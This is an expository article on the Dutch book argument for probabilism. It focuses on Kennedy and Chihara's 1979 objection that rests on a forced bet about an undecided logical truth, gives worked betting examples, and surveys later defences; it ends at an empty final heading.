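# Kennedy and Chihara's 1979 critique of the Dutch book argument

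## De Finetti's argument from betting losses to the laws of probability

The Dutch book argument is a philosophical argument that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. According to the argument, someone who bets as she believes, and whose degrees of belief break those laws, would accept a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at the idea independently in the late 1920s. Ramsey mentioned it only briefly, while de Finetti built a theory of probability on it.

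*The Dutch book argument: Its logical flaws, its subjective sources*, by Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 1979 (volume 36, pages 19 to 33). Some of it was worked out in a seminar that Chihara had taught with Ernest Adams two years before. Its title plays on de Finetti's *Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources* (1937). Gillies explains in *The subjective theory* that de Finetti's logical laws are the constraints every rational person must respect, and that each person must use their own judgment to choose among the many probabilities these laws allow. Kennedy and Chihara reject the step from the odds a person should post to what she should believe.

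### Measuring belief by betting

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident a person is that a statement is true. Ramsey looked for a way to measure it. He could imagine an instrument that would read it off the body, something like a lie detector, but no such instrument existed. He also considered the intensity of a feeling of conviction, but rejected it because people have almost no feeling about the things they take most for granted. He decided to measure belief by how people act. Someone who goes to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run, and an actual bet puts a number on the same readiness to act.

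In each of these bets, the buyer pays a price and receives a fixed sum, the stake, if a certain statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price divided by the stake is the betting quotient. At a quotient of 0.4, a bet with a $100 stake costs $40, so the buyer ends up $60 ahead if the statement is true and $40 behind if it is false. With quotient *q* and stake *S*, her net result is *S* − *qS* if the statement is true and −*qS* if it is false. The seller's result is the reverse.

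A person might name a quotient that misrepresents what she thinks. Gillies describes an arrangement meant to prevent this, in which Mr B names his quotient before a psychologist, Ms A, chooses the size of the stake and whether he will buy or sell. He would name a low figure if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he knows neither, his safest course is to name the figure he believes in. If he also cannot decline the bets, philosophers call this a forced betting situation. The stakes should be small relative to Mr B's wealth, so that worry about ruin doesn't distort his answer, but large enough for him to take the bet seriously. Such experiments are feasible. De Finetti had his students post quotients on Italian football matches, and the porter, whom he had invited to join in, nearly always did best.

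Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the usual reason why the honest figure should equal the degree of belief. Suppose a person believes to degree 0.4 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. A bet that pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise then has an expected payoff of 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $0 = $40, the average of the two outcomes weighted by her confidence in each. If she cares only about money, and about each dollar equally, $40 is the most she should pay for the bet and the least she should accept to sell it.

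### The axioms and the theorem

The laws of probability, in the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them, are three axioms:

1. Non-negativity: Pr(*A*) ≥ 0 for every statement *A*.
2. Normalization: Pr(*A*) = 1 if *A* is a tautology, a sentence true by its logical form alone, such as "it will rain or it will not rain".
3. Finite additivity: Pr(*A* or *B*) = Pr(*A*) + Pr(*B*) if *A* and *B* cannot both be true.

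Degrees of belief or betting quotients that break any of these axioms are incoherent. Some authors strengthen the second axiom to cover every logical truth, or even every necessary truth, not just the tautologies of elementary logic.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money for one side whatever happens. Nobody knows where the name comes from, though R. Sherman Lehman reported in 1955 that it was bookmakers' slang. At a racetrack the bookie posts the odds and the public chooses the bets, but in this literature the person under examination posts the odds and the "bookie" is the opponent who chooses the bets.

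If a person's betting quotients are 0.4 for rain tomorrow and 0.4 for no rain, a bookie can buy both bets from her, each with a $100 stake, for $40 apiece. She receives $80 but must pay $100 on exactly one of the bets, so she loses $20 whether or not it rains.

| Tomorrow | She receives today | She pays out tomorrow | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $80 | $100, on the rain bet | −$20 |
| No rain | $80 | $100, on the no-rain bet | −$20 |

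The bookie can guarantee a profit without a weather forecast because 0.4 and 0.4 add up to less than 1. The axioms require the quotients on a statement and its negation to add up to exactly 1, since additivity makes their sum the quotient on "rain or no rain" and normalization fixes that quotient at 1. If she had posted 0.6 and 0.6, he would have sold her the two bets for $120, and she would have got $100 back.

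The general result, the Dutch book theorem, is that if a set of betting quotients breaks the axioms, some set of bets at those quotients gives one side a net loss in every case. The proof shows how to construct such bets for each axiom. Somebody with a negative quotient, say −0.1, is willing to pay the bookie $10 to take a $100 bet off her hands, so she loses at least $10 whatever happens. For additivity, Schwarz supposes quotients of 0.4 and 0.2 on two statements that cannot both be true, and 0.5 on the statement that one of them is true. With $100 stakes, the bookie sells her the two separate bets for $60 and buys the combined one from her for $50. She owes anything she wins on a separate bet on the combined one, so she loses $10 in every case. If the combined quotient is too high, the bookie buys the separate bets and sells her the combined one.

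The bookie needs a single bet to exploit a person who violates normalization, the rule that a tautology has probability 1. Suppose her quotient on a tautology is 0.9. The bookie buys a $100 bet on it from her for $90. Because the tautology is always true, she must pay him $100, for a net loss of $10. In general she loses (1 − *q*) × *S*, where *q* is her quotient and *S* is the stake. If her quotient is above 1, the bookie sells her the bet instead, and she pays more than $100 for a certain return of $100.

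### Why the converse matters

The argument so far has what Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls a "gaping loophole". Everyone may be open to a Dutch book, including those who obey the axioms, in which case the threat of one is no reason to obey them. Hájek compares this to death, which eventually comes to everyone who breaks a given rule but also to everyone who keeps it.

Conversely, if a set of betting quotients obeys the axioms, no Dutch book can be made at those quotients. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this converse theorem in 1955. Kemeny's proof appeared in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, where he complained that theorists of inductive probability had laid down the axioms without any justification.

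The proof uses weighted averages, as the rain case shows. With quotients of 0.4 on rain and 0.6 on no rain, the bookie may choose any stakes, *S* on rain and *T* on no rain, where a negative stake means that the person sells the bet instead of buying it. Her net gain is 0.6*S* − 0.6*T* if it rains and −0.4*S* + 0.4*T* if it stays dry. Weighting the first figure by 0.4 and the second by 0.6 and adding them gives zero. A weighted average of two negative numbers is negative, so she cannot lose in both cases, whatever the stakes. The same holds for any finite number of bets. At coherent quotients every bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does any package of bets, because its expected gain is the sum of theirs. A package that lost in every case would have an expected gain below zero.

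The result depends on how one words the second axiom. Suppose the axiom covers only the tautologies of elementary logic. "If *b* has property *F*, then something has property *F*" is a logical truth but not a tautology in this narrow sense, so a person could obey the axioms, post a quotient of 0.9 on that sentence, and lose money for certain. Extending the axiom to all logical truths solves the problem for this sentence, but not for "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessary but not a truth of logic. The more truths the axiom covers, the more a person has to know to obey it.

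### From prices to belief

Hájek sets out the argument in four premises, and the numbering here is his:

- P1. A person's degrees of belief match her betting prices.
- P2. If a set of betting prices breaks the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book consisting of bets at those prices. (This is the Dutch book theorem.)
- P3. If there is a Dutch book at her prices, she is susceptible to losses, come what may, at the hands of a bookie.
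- P4. If she is so susceptible, she is irrational.
- C. Therefore, if her degrees of belief break the laws of probability, she is irrational.

Here, a betting price is the price of a bet with a one-dollar stake, so it is the same number as the betting quotient. Hájek adds that a proper statement of the argument should include the converse theorem as a further premise.

P2 is a piece of algebra that mentions neither belief nor irrationality. One could accept the theorem and its converse and still hold that a quotient reveals nothing about what a person believes, or that being open to a loss is no fault in her. Schwarz notes that the theorem is a mathematical result, and that an argument about rational belief also needs philosophical premises. Here, the conclusion C depends on P1 for its connection to belief and on P4 for its criticism of anyone.

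P3 adds assumptions to the theorem, though it looks like a restatement of it. The person with quotients of 0.4 and 0.4 loses $20 only if a bookie turns up, he buys rather than sells, and she agrees to both bets. If a confused or generous bookie sold her the same two bets, she would be sure to gain $20. She might also accept either bet alone but refuse the pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. She may be happy to risk $2 on either of two wagers, but not to risk all $4 and have to walk home. P3 therefore assumes that she values a package of bets at the sum of the values of its parts. In P4, Hájek takes "irrational" to mean falling short of an ideal suited to an agent who knows every truth of logic, which no human does.

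De Finetti made P1 true by definition. On his early view, a person's degree of belief is the betting quotient she would post under the conditions that Gillies describes, much as a length is what a measuring rod shows. This raises the usual doubts about defining a state of mind by one kind of behaviour, since a person may have reasons for posting a quotient that have nothing to do with how confident she is. Betting with money adds another difficulty, because a dollar is worth more to someone who needs exactly that dollar to get home. By 1964, however, de Finetti thought that a formulation in terms of expected utility, like Ramsey's, would be better, and in one of his last papers he wrote that betting belongs, strictly speaking, to the theory of games and not to probability.

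Ramsey tied belief to preference in general, with bets as one instance. He held that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, which her preferences among options reveal. He took the stakes to be amounts of whatever she ultimately values, not money. This removes the bus fare problem if one can make sense of such amounts, which Gillies doubts. Ramsey also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. His approach supports P1 better than a definition does, because it makes the link between belief and betting part of a theory of how people choose. But as Hájek observes, it also threatens to make the Dutch book argument superfluous. If rational preferences already bring probabilistic degrees of belief with them, the argument adds little. Ramsey himself was less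 interested in the lost money than in the inconsistency he saw behind it.

The rain example also shows a further problem with P1. Suppose the person's *degrees of belief*, and not just her quotients, are 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Averaging the payouts, as Schwarz does, gives a fair price of 0.4 × $100 + 0.4 × $0 = $40 for the $100 bet on rain. But she could just as well choose the price of *p* dollars at which her expected gain equals her expected loss. Then 0.4 × (100 − *p*) = 0.4 × *p*, so the price is $50. The two methods give different prices because her degrees of belief don't add up to 1. If she uses the second method for both bets, she posts quotients of 0.5 and 0.5, which no bookie can exploit, even though her degrees of belief are still incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013 that calling a bet fair when its quotient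 matches one's degree of belief presupposes that degrees of belief in a statement and in its negation add up to 1, which is already a good part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

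## Kennedy and Chihara's objection: a forced bet on an undecided logical statement

### Refusing the bets

The person with quotients of 0.4 on rain and 0.4 on no rain can avoid her $20 loss by refusing to bet, without changing her mind about the weather. She may also never meet anyone who looks for incoherent quotients. Hájek names Kennedy and Chihara, Henry Kyburg, and David Christensen among the philosophers who pressed this kind of objection. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, also cites Kennedy and Chihara for the thought that a person is unlikely to meet a cunning enough bettor.

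A defender could answer that the mere possibility of such a bookie is enough. Hájek compares this to avoiding Venice because only people who go there can die a painful death there. That is hardly a reason to stay away, since it matters how likely the death is and how much one wants to see the city. Likewise, the threat from the bookie depends on how likely she thinks it is that he exists, means her harm and will take whichever side of each bet he needs. If she puts the chance at one in a thousand, her quotients give her an expected loss of two cents. If she thinks a generous bookie, who would sell her both bets, is just as likely, the expected loss is zero. The laws of probability don't determine how likely either bookie is, since his existence is an ordinary matter of fact.

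The defender could also add a premise that a rational person accepts every bet whose expected value, by her own degrees of belief, is at least zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this premise false, because people have good reasons to turn down some fair bets. A large bet may make them anxious, and Ramsey had already noted a "reluctance to bother with trifles" when the bet is small.

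### Forcing the bets

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to repair the argument in *A Modified Dutch Book Argument* (1976). They began with a forced betting situation in which nothing matters except the money, and every dollar counts equally. They argued that incoherence is irrational in that situation, then used a universalising principle to extend this verdict to all other situations.

Forcing her to bet doesn't guarantee that she loses, because the opponent might pick the sides that give her a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that incoherent quotients could be the better ones to post if she had reason to expect this. One can rule this out by also making the situation competitive, so that the opponent tries to win as much as he can and makes no mistakes. Quotients of 0.4 and 0.4 are then plainly a bad idea, because they give him $20 for every $100 staked,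 and he can raise the stake until she is bankrupt.

Kennedy and Chihara pointed out that even a forced bettor may be safe, because the opponent may need to know a very complicated logical truth to make the book. Suppose the bettor posts 0.6 on a statement *A* and 0.5 on a statement *B*, and *A* entails *B*, but only by a proof hundreds of pages long. The opponent could sell her a $100 bet on *A* for $60 and buy a $100 bet on *B* from her for $50. Whenever she wins on *A* she owes the winnings on *B*, so she loses at least $10. But an opponent who has never seen the proof would see nothing wrong with the two numbers. The Dutch book theorem guarantees that a losing set of bets exists, but not that anyone can find it. The opponent can't rely on a routine check of her quotients either, because no general procedure decides whether a given sentence is a logical truth. An opponent stipulated to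 play perfectly would need to know more logic than anybody does.

The universalising principle has its own problems. Skyrms asks whether a rational person must always act as if she faces a cunning bettor, even when she doesn't. Kennedy and Chihara state the principle on page 29 of their paper, and Davidson and Pargetter adopted their wording when defending the argument in *In Defence of the Dutch Book Argument* (1985). Pargetter presumably found the wording fair, since he was one of the two people who had originally relied on the principle.

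The principle surely fails for actions. Someone who falls into a lake should kick off her boots, but it doesn't follow that she should go barefoot on land. The principle is more plausible for beliefs. A person's evidence about tomorrow's rain is the same whether or not she is forced to bet on it, so if a degree of belief is a bad response to that evidence when she is forced to bet, it is a bad response otherwise too. The repair can therefore work only if the forced bet exposes a fault in her beliefs as well as in the odds she posts. Kennedy and Chihara denied that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that incoherent degrees of belief need not be irrational, even where it is irrational to post incoherent quotients.

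### Odds on a statement that is logically true or logically false

Davidson and Pargetter report the case that supports this claim. A person is forced to post betting quotients on a statement *p* and on its negation. She knows that one of the two is a logical truth but isn't sure which, so her degree of belief in *p* is neither 0 nor 1. Yet an opponent can make a Dutch book against her unless she posts 1 on one statement and 0 on the other.

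Let *p* be the statement that the digit at some very distant decimal place of π is less than 8. (The example and the sums of money here are illustrations, not Kennedy and Chihara's own.) Arithmetic alone determines whether *p* is true, so *p* is either necessarily true or necessarily false, and it counts as a logical truth or falsehood if "logical" is taken broadly enough to include arithmetic. A sentence of pure logic would work less well as an example. A logical truth in the narrow sense holds under every interpretation and a logical falsehood under none, so someone who knew that a sentence was one or the other could find out which by checking it in an imaginary world with a single object. The digit of π can't be found that way, and the bettor can't compute it before she has to post her odds. Eight of the ten digits are less than 8, and she has no reason to favour any digit over another,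 so she believes *p* to degree 0.8 and its negation to degree 0.2.

Her quotients of 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 1, so if *p* were about rain, no bookie could make a Dutch book against her. Here, though, an opponent who has computed the digit needs only one bet to guarantee that she loses. If *p* is true, he buys a $100 bet on it from her for $80, and she has to pay him $100. If *p* is false, he sells her the same bet for $80, and it is worthless. She loses $20 in the first case and $80 in the second. Either loss was certain when the bet was made, because the digit could not have been different.

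Now suppose that she knows her opponent has the answer. If she posts a quotient of *q* with a $100 stake, she will lose 100(1 − *q*) dollars if *p* is true and 100*q* dollars if it is false. Weighting these by her degrees of belief gives

expected loss = 0.8 × 100(1 − *q*) + 0.2 × 100*q* = 80 − 60*q* dollars.

This falls as *q* rises, so her best choice is to post 1. The table compares four quotients, and its last column gives the expected loss for someone whose degree of belief in *p* is 0.5.

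| Quotient posted on *p* | Loss if *p* is true | Loss if *p* is false | Expected loss at belief 0.8 | Expected loss at belief 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $80 | $50 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.8 | $20 | $80 | $32 | $50 |
| 1 | $0 | $100 | $20 | $50 |

Her expected loss is $32 if she posts her actual degree of belief and $20 if she posts 1. If the digit is an 8 or a 9, posting 1 loses her $100, and that quotient was open to a Dutch book all along. But posting 1 gives her an 80 per cent chance of losing nothing, while any quotient strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a loss.

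The same holds for other degrees of belief. If she believes *p* to degree *b*, her expected loss is 100[*b* + (1 − 2*b*)*q*] dollars, so her best quotient is 1 whenever *b* is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. An observer could tell from her posted odds only whether *b* was above or below one half, which makes this a poor method of measuring belief.

At exactly one half, every quotient has the same expected loss, $50. Only 0 and 1 avoid a certain loss, but it isn't obvious that she should care. If she posts 0.5, she loses exactly $50, and if she posts 1, she has an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. If every dollar counts equally, as Jackson and Pargetter's set-up requires, she has no reason to prefer either. A more cautious person, for whom losing the second $50 would hurt more than losing the first, would choose the certain loss, and that would hardly be foolish. In Hájek's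 more lopsided example, a sure loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

The bettor no longer does best by naming the figure she believes in, because of how her opponent chooses sides. In Gillies's version of the forced bet, Mr B named the figure he believed in because he couldn't tell whether he would be buying or selling. The bettor on π can't tell either, but she knows she will get the losing side, since she will be selling if *p* is true and buying if it is false. Hájek lists this sort of correlation, between the truth of a statement and the placing of a bet on it, among the circumstances in which a person's betting price differs from her degree of belief.

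None of this gives her a reason to *believe* *p* to degree 1. Her evidence is still that eight digits in ten are less than 8, which makes 0.8 a sensible degree of belief and 0.3 a bad one. Yet the knowing opponent can make a book at 0.3 as easily as at 0.8, so openness to a Dutch book doesn't distinguish the good estimate from the bad one. The only quotient on *p* that he can't exploit is 1 if the digit is less than 8 and 0 if it isn't, and she has no evidence that would justify certainty either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that degrees of belief that guide action should generally reflect a person's evidence, and that here the laws of probability seem to require that they do not. It adds that someone with no idea about the status of a logical truth might reasonably have a confidence of 0.5, or adopt no particular level of confidence.

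This is a serious problem for the universalising argument. The forced situation was meant to reveal a person's beliefs, but here she rationally posts 1 while rationally believing the statement only to degree 0.8. Assessing her odds therefore doesn't assess her belief. Hájek's premise P1, that degrees of belief match betting prices, fails under the conditions that Jackson and Pargetter introduced to make the argument work.

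### An opponent who knows no more than the bettor

The arithmetic of the table doesn't depend on π. A bettor who believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain, and whose opponent knows tomorrow's weather infallibly, has the same expected losses and the same reason to post 1. Defenders of the argument usually exclude such an opponent. Hájek notes the common assumption that the bookie knows no more than the bettor about contingent matters, meaning matters that could have turned out otherwise. He thinks the assumption is unnecessary, because a bookie who knew the weather could take the bettor's money in the actual circumstances but would have lost in others, so his bets would not be a Dutch book. The digit of π is the same in all possible circumstances, so the winning bets of a mathematician who knew it would still count as a Dutch book under this definition.

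Davidson and Pargetter exclude the mathematician too. They require that, in the forced betting situation, the opponent has no knowledge the bettor lacks when he specifies the direction of the bet. They didn't invent this condition just for Kennedy and Chihara's case, since Len O'Neill and John Bigelow had shown them other examples of essentially the same kind. They argue that the trouble arises only if the opponent already knows whether *p* is logically true or logically false when he picks his side. Without that knowledge he cannot make sure that she loses, even if he computes the digit afterwards.

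This repairs the link between odds and belief well. Suppose the opponent has the same evidence as the bettor and also believes *p* to degree 0.8, so both value a $100 bet on *p* at $80. If she posts 1, he will sell her the bet for $100, and she expects to lose $20. If she posts 0.5, he will buy it from her for $50, and she expects to lose $30. Her expected loss is $100 times the distance between her quotient and 0.8. It is zero only if she posts 0.8, so her best quotient is again her actual degree of belief.

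But the condition weakens the argument. At quotients of 0.8 on *p* and 0.2 on its negation, the opponent can no longer guarantee himself a profit, so the threat of a sure loss gives her no reason to give up her doubt about *p*. Yet if *p* is true, her degree of belief of 0.8 violates the stronger form of the second axiom, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. Similarly, the opponent can't exploit the bettor who posted 0.6 on *A* and 0.5 on *B* if neither player has seen the proof that *A* entails *B*.

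He can still exploit her if she posts 0.8 on *p* and 0.4 on its negation. He sells her both bets for $120 and pays back $100. He only needs to know that exactly one of the two statements is true, which she knows as well. The restricted argument therefore still supports the rule that a person should give probability 1 to the logical truths she *recognises*, and should add her degrees of belief for statements she recognises as incompatible. This conclusion is weaker than the one de Finetti's argument was meant to establish, and it allows rational doubt about a theorem nobody has proved.

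Davidson and Pargetter can't keep the condition and avoid the weaker conclusion by reading "knowledge" generously. On that reading, the bettor in a sense already has everything she needs except time, because she knows the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, and the digit follows from these. But then the mathematician who has computed the digit knows nothing she doesn't, so the condition no longer excludes him. It excludes him only if "knowledge" means what a person has actually worked out, and in that case the argument doesn't count against her doubt about *p*.

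The defender therefore has to choose between a knowing opponent and one as ignorant as the bettor, and neither version shows that it is irrational to doubt a logical truth one hasn't recognised. A bettor who doubts *p* is certain to lose to a knowing opponent only if she posts odds that reflect her doubt, and she has good reason not to. She has good reason to post what she believes if her opponent is equally ignorant, but then her doubt doesn't lead to certain loss. Davidson and Pargetter might not mind, since they want to defend a probability that a person can identify with belief "or some sort of idealised belief", and an ideal believer who recognised every logical truth would never be in the bettor's position.

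Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives a different answer for the digit of π. She counts a person as incoherent only if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. A truth of pure logic holds under every interpretation, so a bet against it always loses. A bet against a fact about π apparently does not, because one can reinterpret the words "digit" and "π" so that the statement is false. The test needs no assumption about what the opponent knows, but it still does not allow doubt about a truth of pure logic, however hard the proof is to find.

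Others also separated rational odds from rational belief. Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz, whom Kennedy and Chihara had thanked for ideas and criticisms, published an analysis of rational betting in 1980. Skyrms cites it for less trivial examples of how the best odds to post depend on what one knows about the people who will bet. Depending on the details, he writes, these odds can differ widely from one's degrees of belief and can even be incoherent.

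Suppose a racetrack bookmaker believes that each of two horses has a 0.5 chance of winning, and that one of them must win. If his customers will pay $55 for a $100 bet on either horse, he can sell one bet on each for a total of $110 and pay out $100. His quotients of 0.55 and 0.55 add up to more than 1 and earn him a sure $10, while the coherent pair that matches his beliefs would earn him nothing. He can do this because his customers only buy. If they could also choose to sell, he would risk paying $55 for a bet that he values at $50. His profit doesn't depend on anyone knowing more than anyone else about the horses, so Davidson and Pargetter's condition has no bearing on it.

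## Later defences: inconsistent prices without a bookie

The racetrack bookmaker who asks $55 for a bet he values at $50 has incoherent betting quotients, but nothing is wrong with his beliefs. Defenders of the Dutch book argument can grant both this and that most people will never meet anyone who wants to exploit them. In their view, the sure loss is only a symptom of valuing the same thing at two different prices, which is a fault whether or not anyone trades with the person.

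### One thing at two prices

Skyrms illustrates this with a rich dealer in gold contracts. Skyrms calls him a bookie, but he is examining the dealer's own prices. The dealer will buy or sell any number of contracts that pay a pound of gold if a horse called Stewball wins a race, and he values each at one ounce. He also values a contract on another horse, Molly, at one ounce, but he values a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins at four ounces. A customer with two ounces buys one contract on each horse and sells the dealer one contract on either winning.

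| Winner | Gain from today's trades | Payout on the separate contracts | Owed on the combined contract | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewball | 2 ounces | 1 pound | 1 pound | 2 ounces |
| Molly | 2 ounces | 1 pound | 1 pound | 2 ounces |
| Another horse | 2 ounces | nothing | nothing | 2 ounces |

The customer now has four ounces and can buy two contracts on each horse, and so on. Ten rounds turn two ounces into 2,048.

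The dealer's prices are odd even without the customer. The two horses can't both win, so a Stewball contract and a Molly contract together pay what the combined contract pays. The dealer values the same payoff at two ounces under one description and four under another.

Skyrms finds this diagnosis in Ramsey's brief remark on the subject. Ramsey wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, his choice would depend on the form in which the options were put to him, "which would be absurd". He then added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person. For Skyrms the cunning bettor is just a dramatic device. He lists Kennedy and Chihara, along with Hilary Putnam, Kyburg and Clark Glymour, among the critics whose concerns "operate at the level of the dramatic device" and don't address the underlying logic. That is a fair answer to the objection that cunning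 bettors are rare, but less obviously an answer to the forced bet on an undecided logical statement, where the question is whether the bettor's doubt is a fault at all.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". A person has it if she gives the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, and both guide her choices. Armendt doesn't think losing money is what makes this wrong. If someone offered her a fortune to be inconsistent, it could be rational to accept, but her beliefs would still be flawed. The flaw need not make her crazy or blameworthy, since it may be a small slip in a complicated situation. Hájek wonders whether having two prices is inconsistency or only inconstancy, as when diners call a chef inconsistent. Armendt's condition that the person holds both evaluations at the same time partly answers this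 worry, because the chef's cooking varies from one evening to the next.

### Whether the values of separate bets add up

Frederic Schick, in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), denied that the value of several bets taken together must be the sum of their separate values. In Skyrms's example, a bet that pays a sow and a boar if a coin lands heads may be worth more than the combined values of two separate bets, one paying the sow and the other the boar. The gold dealer could likewise insist that two contracts held together are worth more to him than the sum of their prices, and he would not be at fault for pricing different things differently.

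Skyrms replies that putting goods together differs from adding up their values. If the bets pay in units of utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome, two units are worth twice as much as one by definition. He thinks that citing the sow and the boar against addition is like citing the fact that a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts. The definition covers only the payoffs. To show that the values of uncertain bets also add, Skyrms assumes that replacing a bet in a combination with another of equal value doesn't change the value of the whole. Schick could reject this assumption too.

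To answer these critics, Skyrms adapts an argument from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that never requires anyone to hold two bets together. In the rain case, suppose a person values a $100 bet on rain at $40 and a $100 bet on no rain at $40 (the amounts are illustrative), and every dollar counts equally for her. Someone tosses a fair coin and gives her the first bet if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails.

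| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 | $0 |
| Tails | $0 | $100 |

She gets a bet that she values at $40 however the coin lands, so the arrangement is worth $40 to her. But she also has an even chance of $100 whatever the weather, which makes the same arrangement worth $50. The two figures agree only if she values each bet at $50.

This argument is harder to resist than the one from the horses, but it can be resisted. A person who dislikes unknown odds might say that the coin gives her a known chance of one half, which neither bet offers by itself, so she values the arrangement at $50 though she would value either bet at $40 once she held it. She would then have to explain why she expects to be $10 worse off as soon as the coin lands, whatever the result.

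### Fair bets that nobody has to accept

Skyrms and Armendt locate the fault in how a person values her options. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, disagrees. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow has made a mistake about the weather, and this does not seem to be fundamentally a mistake in her preferences. A being with no preferences could make it too. One could reply that a belief consists partly in a disposition to prefer certain bets. But beliefs also typically produce other beliefs, and the laws of probability are interesting as rules only because a person can believe strongly that it will rain without believing as strongly that it will rain or snow. If that connection between beliefs can fail, Christensen argues, so can the connection between believing and preferring.

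In *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had already identified a person's degree of belief with the betting quotient she thinks fair, whether or not she would be willing to bet. A quotient is fair if it gives neither side an advantage. If each of several bets gives no advantage, they presumably give none together. But a Dutch book guarantees one side a profit, so the quotients that allow it can't all be fair, and someone who thinks they are has contradictory opinions about fairness. Christensen objects that a person could believe a statement to degree 0.4 without believing that 0.4 is its fair quotient.

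In his own version, degrees of belief "sanction" bets as fair, which means that they justify a person in evaluating those bets as fair even if she doesn't in fact do so. A belief of two thirds, for example, sanctions a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $2 if it is false. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, restricts the argument to "simple agents", who value money, value every dollar equally, and value nothing else:

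1. If degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some set of bets at matching odds inflicts a sure loss.
2. A simple agent's degrees of belief sanction bets at matching odds as fair.
3. For a simple agent, a set of odds is defective if it allows bets that are logically guaranteed to leave him with less money.
4. If a simple agent's beliefs sanction each of the odds in a defective set, the beliefs are defective.

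The restriction answers Schick's worry. Someone who already has a roast duck may have little use for a second one, so two bets that each pay a duck can be fair separately but a bad deal together. A simple agent doesn't have this problem, because he wants his millionth dollar as much as his first. Christensen concedes that no such agent has ever existed, but he thinks the agent's simple values only make the fault in his beliefs easier to see, and that the same beliefs would be just as defective in someone who also cared about things other than money.

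Patrick Maher objected that the argument needs the further premise that if a person's beliefs sanction each of two bets as fair, they also sanction their sum. Suppose a simple agent believes a statement to degree one third and its negation to degree one third. A defender can't criticise him by appealing to the rule that these degrees of belief must add up to 1, because the argument is meant to establish that rule. Christensen replies that step 4 relies only on a general idea that beliefs should fit together, which would appeal to people with no opinion about how probabilities add. It probably would appeal to them, but someone who thinks that a third and a third are the right response to very thin evidence has considered the addition rule and rejected it, and she can say that her beliefs fit together in a different way.

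Hedden's difficulty applies to step 2, because the agent whose credences in a proposition and its negation are both a third could just as well call half the stake the fair price. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, suggests one answer, which is that an agent is at least *permitted* to pay any price that the usual link between belief and betting requires or permits. The agent's beliefs would then still permit the losing prices, even if they also permitted better ones.

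Hájek's *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005) raises a problem for any argument that relies on bets a person considers fair. The person with quotients of 0.4 on rain and 0.4 on no rain considers it just as fair to buy both bets as to sell them, and buying them gives her a sure gain. No coherent set of quotients allows a sure gain from bets at exactly those quotients. So if the possible sure loss counts against incoherence, the possible sure gain should count equally in its favour.

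He repairs the argument by considering all the bets that are fair *or better* from the person's point of view. Someone who would pay $40 for a bet would also pay $39. A person with coherent quotients of 0.4 and 0.6 will therefore accept the two bets at $39 and $60, spending $99 to collect a certain $100. Everyone can now make a sure gain, but still only people with incoherent quotients can face a sure loss, because the proof of the converse theorem also covers bets that are better than fair.

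### A second agent with the same beliefs

Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, keeps real bets but has someone else make them. X is any person with incoherent degrees of belief, who may hate gambling or care nothing about money. Y has the same degrees of belief as X, but she always chooses the option with the highest expected value and cares only about how much money she will make from the transaction in front of her. If a bookie offers Y the bets that make up a Dutch book, she accepts them and loses money. Her desires are strange but not irrational, and her method of choosing is sound, so the fault must lie in her beliefs. Whether beliefs are rational doesn't depend on what a person wants, so X's beliefs are irrational too.

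Schwarz has to exclude statements in which Y's confidence would change if she bet on them. For example, Y may be confident that she will buy no bets today, but she shouldn't pay much for a bet on it, since buying the bet would make the statement false. Schwarz assumes that the laws that hold for the remaining statements also hold for the excluded ones.

He is less happy with the claim that Y's loss shows irrationality. She considers one transaction at a time, so it isn't clear why she should care about their total. If she did, she might not complete the Dutch book. Suppose her degrees of belief are 0.4 and 0.2 in two statements that can't both be true, and 0.5 in the statement that one of them is true. She has already paid $40 and $20 for $100 bets on the first two, and the bookie now offers her $50 for a $100 bet on the third. If she sells it to him, she is certain to lose $10 overall. If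 she refuses, she gains $40 overall if one of the statements is true and loses $60 otherwise. If she takes the chance that one is true to be 0.4 + 0.2, she values refusing at $0 and should refuse. If she takes it to be 0.5, she values refusing at −$10 and might as well sell. So she can escape the sure loss, but only if she calculates from 0.4 and 0.2 and ignores the 0.5. Her choice then depends on how she describes the bet, which Ramsey called absurd.

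### Half confidence in an undecided statement

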